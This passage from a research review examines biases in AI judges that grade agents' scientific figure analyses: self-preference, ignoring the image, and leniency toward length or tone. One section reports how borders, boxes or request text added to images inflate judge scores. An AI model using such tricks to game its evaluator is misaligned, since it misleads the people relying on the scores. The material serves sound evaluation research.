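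The matching controls for quality only roughly. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the tolerance for calling two answers equal. When three experts grouped cases chosen to be difficult by quality, their groups agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. Some "equal" pairs therefore contain a better answer, and it will more often come from the stronger writer, whose low scores are more likely to be mistakes. This would make strong writers seem to favor their own answers more than they do.

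A more basic problem is that the baseline does not remove general preferences for style and length, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. It counts each answer in a pair as the designated one in turn, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the same answer in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat's baseline of 43.4% means that it chose consistently on about 87% of pairs of other models' answers. A judge that prefers bullet points and also writes in them will keep choosing its own answers, so the measured bias can include a preference for a style that many other models share.

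Family preference could also affect the quality scores. Yang and colleagues meant to exclude relatives of the two scoring models, but the 20 models include two of Google's Gemma 3 models, and one of the scoring models is Google's Gemini. If Gemini overrated the Gemma answers, answers from other models with equal scores would actually be slightly better. An unbiased Gemma judge would often choose those better answers, so the test would underestimate a Gemma judge's self-preference.

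### Blind comparisons of definitions

The largest published gap comes from Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Four language models wrote dictionary definitions, and the same four models judged 8,000 blind comparisons among these and definitions from five established English dictionaries. The preference for a judge's own definitions reached 73.3 percentage points. (Order mattered too, with the first definition winning 65.7% of the time.)

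Hiding the author's name stops a judge from reacting to it, but doesn't control for the quality of the definitions. The abstract mentions no independent ratings of them, so some of the gap may exist because the models' definitions are clearer than the dictionary's. All four judges might also prefer modern machine prose to the compressed style of a dictionary, which would be a preference for machine text in general.

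The judges' low agreement is weak evidence that quality isn't the whole explanation. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.357. Obvious differences in quality should have led them to similar verdicts. Still, the 73.3-point figure only measures how differently the judges chose. Measuring bias would require a comparison with lexicographers' ratings.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found much smaller preferences in *PRIMEAPE*, for which they collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. They tested whether judges favoured their own or related models' responses more than both the annotators and unrelated judges did. In nine of twelve combinations of judge and response model, the excess was between 5.2 and 11.0 points.

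Judges did not consistently favour models from their own developer. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's responses by 11.0 points, the largest excess in the study. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

The preference also varied by criterion, averaging 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but 1.7 for safety. Annotators rated 94.6% of pairs as ties on safety, so the low figure may partly reflect how rarely the responses differed. However, Mikhailov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues that also found more self-preference on subjective rubrics, such as tone, than on verifiable ones. If this holds for figure analysis, self-preference would affect a grade for clarity more than a check that the main peak is at 8 dB.

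### Judges that see images

The most direct evidence about multimodal judges comes from photo captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models caption 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without, producing nearly 1.3 million scores.

The average scores were arranged in a table with one column per judge and one row per writer. Standardizing each column removes differences in severity between judges. Standardizing each row then removes differences in quality between writers, because every judge in a row scores the same captions. The result shows whether a judge scores a writer's captions higher than the other judges do, after adjusting for differences in severity.

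All 12 judges rated their own captions higher than the judges did on average, both with and without references. If each judge had been equally likely to rate its own captions above or below that average, the chance of all 12 rating them above it would be about 1 in 4,000.

These values are in standard deviations between judges, and with 12 judges the highest possible value is about 3.3. InternVL2.5-8B's value of 3.02 therefore means that it was almost the only judge to rate its captions so highly. The value doesn't show how many points the model added to its own score, which benchmark designers would need to know.

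References did not reliably reduce the judges' preference for their own outputs. With references, GPT-4o's value fell from 1.08 to 0.55, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 1.84 to 2.64. In one case, Gemini gave full marks to its own caption about a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Giving a judge the authors' passage may therefore help it find errors without making it impartial.

Koyama and colleagues also found preferences between related models. Four of the models use a Qwen language model, and 9 of their 12 judgments of one another's captions were above zero. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four had a higher count. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that inherited parts of its training pipeline. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly preferred each other's captions, although they come from different companies. Checking the developer's name is therefore not enough to identify the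 models related to a judge.

Captioning everyday photographs tests much less than analyzing a scientific figure does, and Koyama and colleagues did not study other visual tasks. A useful next experiment would be to apply the same method to figure analyses and report the preferences in points as well as standard deviations.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared training

Early explanations focused on models recognizing their own outputs. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models better at recognizing their own news summaries also favoured them more. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction to the same kind of summaries, the preference disappeared. On one collection, GPT-4 was 17.8 points less likely to choose its own worse summary than another model's worse summary. This weakens the evidence for this explanation but doesn't rule it out for judges that still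 favour their own outputs after the correction.

A simpler explanation is that judges favour familiar text. *Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

PPL = exp[−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ],

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the preceding ones. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2; at one quarter, it would be 4. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, which produced it by choosing likely tokens. A related model may find the same text familiar, so this mechanism could explain family preference too.

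Koyama and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri and the other by Ohi and colleagues, in which judges overrated text to which they assigned high probability. Koyama's group expected multimodal judges to do the same. Their results fit this prediction, but the scores alone don't show whether high probability or something else produced them.

Chen and colleagues tested the role of wording by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers before the judge saw them. The DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when the answers were rewritten in an "attractive" style, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.4 to 5.9 when they were rewritten in a humorous style. These results support familiarity as the explanation, because rewriting changes the wording much more than the content. However, rewriting might also have made the answers more equal in quality, which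 would bring the correct win rate closer to 50% and reduce how much guessing adds to the DBG score.

In a test of shared training data, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were finetuned on the same conversations. When paired with each other, the resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own instruction-trained versions. Shared data appears to reduce self-preference, but each model may instead have come to overrate the other's answers as much as its own, which would be a preference for related models. Distinguishing these explanations would require a third model with different training.

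Chen and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-trained version each gave more attention to its own answers than the other model did. Attention is the weight a model gives to each token as it processes a text. This is weak evidence about what causes the preference, since the greater attention could equally result from familiarity.

### Changing the judge's task

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that showed it strongly. Their judge compares two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins most of the five comparisons wins overall. The average depends heavily on LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. If 31.5% is the plain average of the four reductions, bias in the other three models fell by only about 19% on average.

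The remedy makes the judge compare two answers directly on each of five dimensions. Yang and colleagues describe separate scores on the same dimensions as their baseline, and Anagent's judge works much like that baseline. The remedy's results are therefore not evidence that scoring each dimension separately reduces self-preference. The reported baseline values also match those from an earlier test in which the judge simply chose one of two answers, so it is hard to tell how much each part of the change contributes. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes made it slightly worse.

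Another remedy is to rewrite every analysis in a common style, but this could change a number or drop a qualification, so a program would at least have to check that no values had changed or gone missing. Combining several judges reduced the preference in Koyama and colleagues' captions, but related judges could still share a preference. The most practical first step is to choose a judge with no known connection to the systems being tested, including a shared base model or training data, and to grade verifiable claims separately from overall quality.

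### Anagent and SciVisAgentBench

Guo and colleagues' expert-tested judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also wrote analyses in their experiments, but their table of judge scores excludes them. All 20 configurations in the table use Qwen or InternVL models, so the published comparisons can't reflect self-preference or an advantage for other GPT models. The judge could still favor one of the included families, as GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-VL2's captions.

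This problem could distort the ranking of models more than it distorts Anagent's measured improvements. If the judge added two points to everything a Qwen model wrote, those points would cancel out in a comparison of the same model with and without Anagent. But finetuning moves the agent's style towards that of human authors, so a judge that prefers typical machine prose would underestimate the gain from finetuning.

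Ai and colleagues ran their agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They chose Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, partly because no agent used it, and say that this entirely separates the judge from the task models. The choice does prevent the judge from favoring its own outputs, but Opus and Sonnet come from the same developer, so the judge could still favor Sonnet's outputs.

They then repeated the scoring with GPT-5.2 as the judge and found similar trends, with Opus giving slightly lower scores on average. GPT-5.2 isn't a neutral judge either, since it was grading agents that ran on GPT-5.2. But any preference the judges have for their own or related models would favor different agents. If an agent running on Claude really leads one running on GPT-5.2 by L points, and the Claude judge adds a points to this lead while the GPT judge subtracts b, the published leads are L + a and L − b, and the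 true lead is between them. So when both judges put the same agent ahead, neither judge's preference for such models can explain the order.

This reasoning assumes that each judge favours its own outputs and those of related models, but Yang and colleagues found the reverse for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the Claude judge underrated Claude agents while the GPT judge overrated GPT agents, both judges would be biased towards the GPT agents, and the rerun would not reveal the bias.

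The benchmark's main finding, that general coding agents outperformed most specialized agents, doesn't depend on this assumption. Both groups included agents running on Claude and on GPT-5.2. On the ParaView tasks, the general agent scored at least 25 points higher than the specialized agent within each model family, which a judge's preference for one family can't explain.

The comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 is more exposed to this bias. Ai and colleagues report that the same specialized agent generally did better with Claude. The table shows the five comparisons that involve the Claude judge, with completion rates in brackets. The last two columns divide the score by the completion rate to estimate the score per completed case.

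| Agent and tasks | Score with Claude | Score with GPT-5.2 | Per completed case, Claude | Per completed case, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatVis, ParaView | 37.4 (54%) | 30.8 (44%) | 69.0 | 69.2 |
| ParaView-MCP, ParaView | 26.4 (53%) | 24.6 (47%) | 49.4 | 52.9 |
| GMX-VMD-MCP, molecules | 60.2 (97%) | 45.7 (67%) | 61.8 | 68.5 |
| BioImage-Agent, bioimages | 57.7 (79%) | 66.7 (82%) | 73.2 | 81.5 |
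| ParaView-MCP, identifying objects | 42.2 (93%) | 26.7 (49%) | 45.5 | 54.1 |

Claude has the higher overall score in four of the five comparisons, but never the higher score per completed case. Its advantage seems to come from finishing more tasks, which the benchmark records without a judge. The division is only approximate, as it was for PSNR, but if the Claude judge strongly favoured images by Claude agents, the scores per completed case would probably show some sign of it.

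The expert study can't settle the question because it included no images by GPT-5.2 agents. For images by Claude agents, the Claude judge's score distribution was the closest of the three tested judges' to the experts', which is mildly reassuring.

A direct test would have experts and both judges score images from both families, then apply the subtraction from the start of this section. Claude Opus 4.6's scores had a root mean square error of about 1.9 points relative to the experts' scores. With errors of that size, detecting a preference of 0.3 points would require about 320 independent scores per family. The existing study had 65 per family, enough to detect only a preference of about 0.7 points or more.

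## Failures to read or use the figure

Suppose an agent's analysis of the signal-to-noise plot puts the main peak at 18 dB instead of 8, and the judge gives it full marks for accuracy. The judge may have misread the plot. It may have been able to read the plot but accepted the agent's number anyway. Or it may have received an image too small to show the axis labels, or no image at all. The score is the same in each case, but the remedies differ, so researchers have to find out which failure occurred.

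### How accurately current models read figures

*PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,119 questions about figures from 1,066 biology preprints. Each question asks for one plotted value, such as the height of a bar, and the correct answer comes from the data deposited with the preprint. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the correct value on 87.5% of questions and within 2% on 73.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.1% and 60.2%. Every model's score fell by between 11 and 24 percentage points when the tolerance was tightened from 5% to 2%.

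An analysis usually mentions several values. If a judge has a 0.875 probability of reading each one to within 5%, and its errors are independent, it will read all five values in a five-value analysis correctly about 51% of the time. With a 2% tolerance, this falls to 22%.

Typical scientific figures are probably harder than the ones in this benchmark. The Claude models that built it chose the clearest mark in each panel. They also discarded any target they misread by 15% or more. This was meant to catch mismatched data files, but it will have removed some hard targets as well.

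Zhang and colleagues describe two recurring errors. On logarithmic axes, models usually recognize the scale but misjudge positions between the labels. One answered 300 where the correct value was 252.59, a 19% error that looks tiny on the plot. Models also tend to report the nearest labelled tick. In one chart, a bar reached 4.99 on an axis labelled from 0 to 4, and eight of the sixteen models answered 4. A judge that made this mistake would mark down an agent that had read the bar correctly.

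Specialist charts are harder still. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 questions about charts that professionals use at work, such as survival curves and wind-speed maps. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, 45.0% at maximum reasoning effort, whereas leading models score about 93% on CharXiv, an older benchmark of scientific figures. The 45% can't be treated as the share of values that the model reads correctly, because *Chartography* kept only questions that at least one leading model had failed, many questions require a calculation as well as a reading, and every part of an answer has to be right. Higher reasoning effort helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the median gain was only 4.5 points, so a judge that misreads a curve may still misread it after reasoning for longer.

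### Removing or swapping the image

Benchmarks that score judges by their agreement with human preferences can't separate these failures. On *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), the best judges then available (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) chose the better of two responses 72% of the time. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that on the benchmark's 2026 successor, the strongest model reaches 75% to 80% and people exceed 90%. Neither result shows how much the judges relied on the images.

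The simplest way to test whether a judge uses an image is to remove it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* did this with six judges released between 2023 and 2025. Without the image, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.5% on the 2024 *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on VL-RewardBench, a collection of harder pairs. No judge's accuracy fell by more than about four points on either benchmark, and the paper concludes that judges are nearly blind to images.

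Part of this result comes from the benchmark. In about 68% of the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* pairs, the answer people preferred was also the one GPT-4o rated more informative from the text alone. A judge could therefore ignore the image, always choose the more informative answer, and be right about 68% of the time, slightly more often than any of the eight judges in the paper's main comparison.

A small drop can also be a large share of what the judge achieves beyond guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this in tests of question answering with

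ρ = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c),

where a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. For a choice between two answers, c is 50%. GPT-4o then keeps 94% of its above-chance accuracy on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* but only 71% on VL-RewardBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost just 2.5 points on VL-RewardBench, keeps 59%. The image clearly mattered to both judges on the harder pairs.

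Accuracy can also stay the same while many individual verdicts change, if as many become wrong as become right. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore tracked individual verdicts on short written analyses. Four proprietary judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blank and in 57% when an unrelated image replaced it. For four open general-purpose judges, the figures were 24% and 41%. A judge that reacts more strongly to a blank image than to an unrelated one is responding partly to whether an image is present, so swapping images is the better test of whether their content matters.

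### Planting an error and editing the chart

A swapped image changes everything at once. To test a single fact, Khanbayov and Kurban planted one false visual claim in an otherwise correct analysis. For example, the analysis might give a bar's value as 40 when the chart shows 30. They then ran two tests:

- *Detection*: with the original chart, does the judge score the correct analysis above the false one?
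- *Image edit*: if the bar in the chart is redrawn at 40, so that the false claim becomes true, does the verdict on that analysis change?

The image-edit score is the share of verdicts that change after the edit, minus the share that change when the image is re-saved unchanged. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one whose verdicts always follow its content scores 1. Nine judges were tested on four datasets, the two largest with 100 items from ChartQA and 104 from HallusionBench. The table shows averages for six of the judges. We calculated the last column ourselves to correct for guessing.

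| Judge | Image-edit score | Detection rate | Detection, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | −0.04 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only recent general-purpose model among the nine, and it did best on both tests.

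Khanbayov and Kurban argue that a low image-edit score doesn't prove that a judge ignores images, because the judge may have failed to read the edited chart. Detection rates exceeded image-edit scores for all nine judges on both of the larger datasets. They estimate that the typical judge acts on only about half of the edits to features it can otherwise read.

This estimate seems too pessimistic because the detection rate includes lucky guesses. When the five open judges received only the text, their detection rates were statistically indistinguishable from 0.5. If a judge reads the value with probability p and otherwise guesses, its detection rate is p + (1 − p)/2, so p is twice the detection rate minus 1. After this correction, GPT-4o's detection rate is lower than its image-edit score, and the gap for Gemini 3.5 Flash nearly disappears. Much of the gap could therefore be luck, although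 the correction is too strong for judges that often give both analyses the same score, since a tie counts as a failure to detect.

The warning about discarding good judges holds in at least one case. On 22 items from ScienceQA, Llama 3.2 Vision detected every planted error, but its image-edit score was 0. Khanbayov and Kurban found that on this dataset the cut-off between favourable and unfavourable verdicts could hide changes in the underlying score. Studies that run this test should therefore keep the scores as well as the verdicts.

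Neither test predicted how often a judge would choose a visually wrong answer from several candidates. On ChartQA, VisualPRM-8B chose one 42% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 11%, although VisualPRM-8B had scored much higher on both tests. A team should therefore test its judge with planted errors in the format the judge will use, whether that is grading one paragraph or choosing between several.

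### Able to read the figure, but following the text

A judge that misses a planted error may have misread the image or relied on the text. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated these explanations by also asking the judge the visual question directly. They counted an error when the judge scored the false answer at least as high as the correct one.

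| Judge | All errors | Also failed the direct question | Answered the direct question correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge after training on planted errors | 14.3% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

More than half of each judge's errors concerned things it could read when asked directly. Some of these errors may have causes other than trusting the text. The direct question tells the model where to look, whereas a judge grading a whole answer has to decide what to check. A judge that misread the figure could also have guessed the right answer to the direct question, which would put its error in the last column. These are small models, so the proportions may differ for the leading judges of late 2026.

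Park and colleagues also found that the original judges identified the worse answer more than 80% of the time when both its reasoning and its visual claim were wrong. When only the visual claim was wrong, accuracy dropped by more than ten points. A planted error should therefore leave the rest of the paragraph intact, or the judge may reject the paragraph for reasons unrelated to the figure.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* found similar behaviour in larger models. In one example, two answers differed on the name of a park, which the photograph doesn't show. When asked directly, the judge said that the image didn't show the name, but it still preferred the answer that invented one. On *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs when the better answer was more informative, but on only 26.3% when it was less informative.

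Making the judge read the image before it grades can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the method. When GPT-4o first wrote its own answer and used it as a reference, its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.1%, because it rejected correct details that its own answer had left out. In a second method, the judge corrected both candidate answers against the image, merged them and compared the originals with the result. This raised overall accuracy to 75.8%. For pairs in which the better answer was less informative, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. On a smaller model, this method took about twice as long as ordinary judging.

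*MJ1* (2026) builds a similar order into the judge itself. The judge describes the images, checks the claims against its description and then gives scores. It works in this order because a model's attention to an image weakens as it writes a long response.

A stricter procedure for figure analysis would hide the agent's numbers from the judge while it reads the plot. One call lists the quantities mentioned in the agent's paragraph, without their values. A second call reads those values from the figure, and a program compares them with the agent's numbers. The text can't influence the reading, although the judge can still misread the plot.

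### Visual features that raise scores

When the agent's output is an image, visual features unrelated to the task can influence the judge. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had eight judges from the GPT, LLaVA and Qwen families score 500 generated pictures before and after small changes, such as added brightness, a black border or boxes drawn around objects. None of the changes made a picture match its description any better.

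A black border raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score from 1.36 to 1.50. It raised the score by about as much when the model was told to disregard superficial changes (1.27 to 1.40) or to reason step by step (1.72 to 1.85). Writing the image request onto the picture had the most consistent effect across judges. For indoor scenes, it raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's average from 1.11 to 2.30. Boxes had a larger effect than the written request on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. For the same scenes, they raised GPT-4o's average from 1.14 to 2.05 and GPT-4.1's from 1.78 to 2.01.

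Not every change had an effect. GPT-4o-mini's average rose in 22 of 34 combinations of change and subject, where chance alone would produce about 17. The boxes may also have helped GPT-4o find objects it had overlooked. Human annotators gave the indoor scenes an average of 2.48, so if the scales are comparable, the boxes brought GPT-4o closer to the human scores. Even so, an agent that happened to draw boxes would have an advantage over one that produced the same picture without them.

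Hwang and colleagues didn't test scientific visualizations, but these also differ in borders, titles and annotations. A team could check its own judge by adding a border to 50 of its agents' images and scoring them again. Brightness is less suitable because changing it can alter the values that colours represent. People could also exploit such weaknesses, so a judge's score shouldn't be the only check when someone benefits from a higher score.

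### Evidence the judge never receives

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of missing data by asking a coding agent the same questions twice, once with the figure and once with its authors' data table. Accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.4%, which removed about three quarters of the errors, and the cost fell by 72%. A judge should therefore receive the data where they are available. It should still see the figure, because the researchers found eight figures that disagreed with their deposited data. A judge with only the table would mark a correct reading of such a figure as wrong.

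Low resolution limits how precisely any model can read values from a figure. Zhang and colleagues reduced every figure to at most 1,600 pixels on its longer side. If a figure has three panels across, each is about 530 pixels wide, and its plotting area might be 400 pixels high. A logarithmic axis covering four powers of ten then has 100 pixels per power of ten, so a one-pixel error changes the value by 2.3% (a factor of 10^(1/100)), which would exceed a 2% tolerance.

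To test whether a judge misreads a figure because the image was reduced, researchers can ask it to read the same values from the reduced figure, the full-size figure and an enlarged crop of the relevant panel. If the readings improve with the larger images, the reduced figure had too little detail for the judge. The crop has to include the legend and any axis labels that the panel shares with its neighbours.

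Some facts, such as the exact data value behind a surface, aren't visible at any resolution and need the kind of settings check that Ai and colleagues use. *NL2SciVis* (Mathai, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies such checks to short ParaView scripts. About 6% of the 5,177 failures in its experiments came from scripts that ran but gave incorrect results, and these failures are the most likely to mislead a judge that sees only the picture. But the settings don't show whether the picture is good, so a judge is still useful for that.

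Withholding the figure can also be sensible. Garre and colleagues don't show their judge the chart, so that it can't replace the expert's reading with its own. They give it the expert's answer instead, with an acceptable range where the answer is a visual estimate, such as 140 to 150 mph for a wind speed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, likewise withholds the images by default and uses criteria that a judge can check against the reference answer. This works for questions with a definite answer, but less well for free-form paragraphs like Anagent's, which may contain correct claims that are missing from the reference.

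### Open judges on chart tasks

Small open models would make judging cheaper and keep unpublished data private. In another paper called *Judging the Judges*, from the ACL 2025 industry track, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested 13 such models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku wrote chart captions and answered questions about charts, and the small models judged these outputs. The researchers compared the small models' verdicts with those of GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, a larger open model trained for judging.

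The best small judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% to 83% of pairwise comparisons, depending on the task. Qwen2-VL-2B agreed on 52% of comparisons for chart questions but only 2.5% for one type of caption, and two other models never agreed with GPT-4o.

Agreement below 10% is far worse than random choice, so poor chart reading can't explain it. Laskar and colleagues counted responses as wrong when their program couldn't extract a verdict, and the weakest models often ignored the instructions or the required format. Idefics-9B agreed with GPT-4o on about 22% of comparisons and followed the format in only 35% of its responses. If the 35% rate also applies to the comparisons, the model agreed with GPT-4o on roughly 60% of those with an extractable verdict. Studies should report unreadable responses separately, because a stricter output format or a better extraction program may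 fix them.

A small judge that matched GPT-4o's verdicts perfectly would also repeat its mistakes. In Khanbayov and Kurban's test, GPT-4o scored the correct analysis above the false one only 65% of the time. Laskar and colleagues had two of their paper's authors rate 100 responses, and these ratings differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 5. If human ratings were spread evenly over that scale, a judge that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 points on average.

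The small judges also seem to have had more trouble with factual correctness, the criterion that most depends on reading the chart, than with other qualities. Laskar and colleagues compared ten of them with LLaVA-Critic-70B on captions about how a chart is constructed. All ten differed more from the larger judge on factual correctness than on informativeness. Laskar and colleagues report that the differences between criteria were not statistically significant, but a paired test on their published averages for these two gives p < 0.001.

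A follow-up, *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (2025), found that 7B judges performed much worse when one prompt covered several criteria. A team using a small judge should therefore ask about factual correctness in a separate prompt.

### A logarithmic axis read as linear

Suppose a figure shows the number of bacteria per millilitre in two cultures over eight hours. The vertical axis is logarithmic, with 10² labelled at the bottom, 10⁶ at the top and unlabelled ticks between them. The untreated culture follows a straight line from the bottom to the top. The treated culture ends three quarters of the way up, at 10⁵.

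According to the passage from the paper, the untreated culture grew exponentially to 10⁶ cells per millilitre, ten times the final count of the treated culture. An agent treats the axis as linear and makes four claims.

| Agent's claim | Correct reading | Judge with only the passage | Judge with only the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untreated culture reached 1,000,000 after eight hours | The same | Can confirm it | Can confirm it |
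| It grew by the same amount every hour | It multiplied by about 3.2 every hour | Can find the error | Can find it by recognizing the scale |
| It had reached about 500,000 after four hours | 10,000 | Can't check it | Can find it by recognizing the scale |
| Treatment reduced the final count by a quarter | By 90% | Can find the error | Can find it by recognizing the scale |

The judge given only the passage can find two of the three errors, but only because the passage happens to describe the growth pattern and the final difference. If the passage had said just that treatment slowed growth, the judge could find none of them.

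The judge that sees only the figure could find all three errors. It wouldn't need to read the figure precisely, since 500,000 is 50 times too high. But if it treats the axis as linear, as the agent did, all four claims will look correct. The judge may be more likely to repeat this mistake when it and the agent are related models. If a crop removes the axis labels and ticks, the judge can't tell from the straight line whether the growth is linear or exponential.

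A judge given both the passage and the figure has the best chance of judging all three claims correctly. The word "exponentially" beside a straight line strongly suggests that the axis is logarithmic, and the figure gives the four-hour value that the passage omits. But the judge could still mark down the two claims that contradict the passage without checking the third against the figure.

If this judge gives the paragraph full marks for accuracy, two questions can help explain why: what kind of scale does the vertical axis have, and what was the untreated count after four hours? A judge that answers "logarithmic" and "about 10,000" can read the figure but didn't use that ability when grading, so it should record its readings before it sees the agent's claims. If it answers "linear" and "about 500,000", the next step is to repeat the questions with a larger image that includes the whole axis.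 If it then answers correctly, the first image lacked the necessary detail. If its answers are still wrong, the judge can't read this kind of figure reliably, and the claims need checking against the underlying data or by an expert.

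## Length, style and leniency towards wrong answers

A judge that can read the figure may still respond to how an analysis is written. An agent could make the same claims in the signal-to-noise paragraph in 60 words or 180, in prose or bullet points, and in a neutral or an excited tone. These choices may reasonably affect a clarity grade, but if they change the accuracy grade, the judge is biased, because they don't make the reading of the plot any more accurate.

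### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers usually test a judge for bias by changing one feature of an output, having the judge assess it again and recording how the verdict changes. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this method into a framework called CALM, which covers 12 biases. It starts with pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. For some biases, a language model pads an answer, rewrites it in an emotional tone or adds an invented citation. For others, a template changes the prompt, for example by adding a statement that 90% of people prefer one of the answers.

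A verdict can also change by chance, so CALM sends the unedited prompt twice and reports two numbers:

- the *robustness rate*, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit;
- the *consistency rate*, the share that stay the same when the prompt is simply repeated.

GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts when one answer gained a fake citation and 85.6% when nothing changed. The citation therefore accounts for about one percentage point of the roughly 15% of verdicts that changed. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call the difference between the two rates the *excess*. The table gives it in percentage points, calculated from the published rates.

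| Judge | Padding | Emotional tone | Fake citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.8 | 19.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 7.5 | 33.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 29.9 | 13.8 |
| GLM-4 | 8.3 | 29.1 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.7 | 33.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2 | 11.0 | 34.3 | 12.5 |

These are 2024 models, and the low numbers for padding are flawed because CALM pads only the worse answer. A judge that penalizes padding still chooses the better answer, so it looks robust. When Lukassen and colleagues repeated nine of the tests in October 2026, they also padded the better answer. All five of the 2026 language models they tested then counted as biased under a rule that requires an excess clearly above 5 points. The newer models penalized padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded it.

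An edit can also change more than intended. One of CALM's angry rewrites begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and most scientists would also prefer the calm version. Lukassen and colleagues point out that an emotional rewrite may make an answer less clear, so the effect of tone alone could be smaller than the effect shown in the table. They found that 2026 judges react to tone as strongly as older ones did.

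CALM's four tones (cheerful, sad, angry and fearful) are rare in scientific writing. A confident tone is more relevant but harder to test, because changing "may indicate" to "shows" also strengthens the claim. A fair edit would change the tone but leave every claim as strong as before, for instance by adding "Strikingly" to the start of a sentence.

Citations matter more for figure analysis, since some passages in AnaBench rely on other papers. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges now tend to distrust them. For a typical decision model, which returns probabilities without an explanation, adding a citation to the worse answer raised accuracy from 66% to 81%, and adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. All the citations were invented, and some were implausible, so the judges may have been right to distrust them. Repeating the test with real references would show whether a judge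 penalizes an agent for citing its sources.

### Whether length still matters

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman and colleagues report almost no length bias. For each of their 21 judges, the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench was below 0.011. They conclude that length has become a much smaller problem since 2023, though they tested only one pairwise rubric, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off.

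*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger association. Four models summarized 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 to 14 words longer on average. After the models revised each summary until it was close to a fixed length, the longer one won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, because a longer summary has room for more facts.

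Both studies report the same kind of correlation, so the choice of statistic can't explain why one found less than 0.011 and the other about 0.25. The materials differ, but the MT-Bench values are also strangely small. If length and verdict were unrelated, a correlation across 2,391 pairs would still have a standard error of about 0.02, yet 17 of the 21 values are below 0.005. The judges all saw the same pairs, so a single coincidence could have made many of the values small. There could also be an error in how the two orders were combined. If the calculation reversed the lengths but not the verdicts, the results from the two orders would largely cancel out. Until someone recalculates the values from the raw verdicts, they are weak evidence that length no longer matters.

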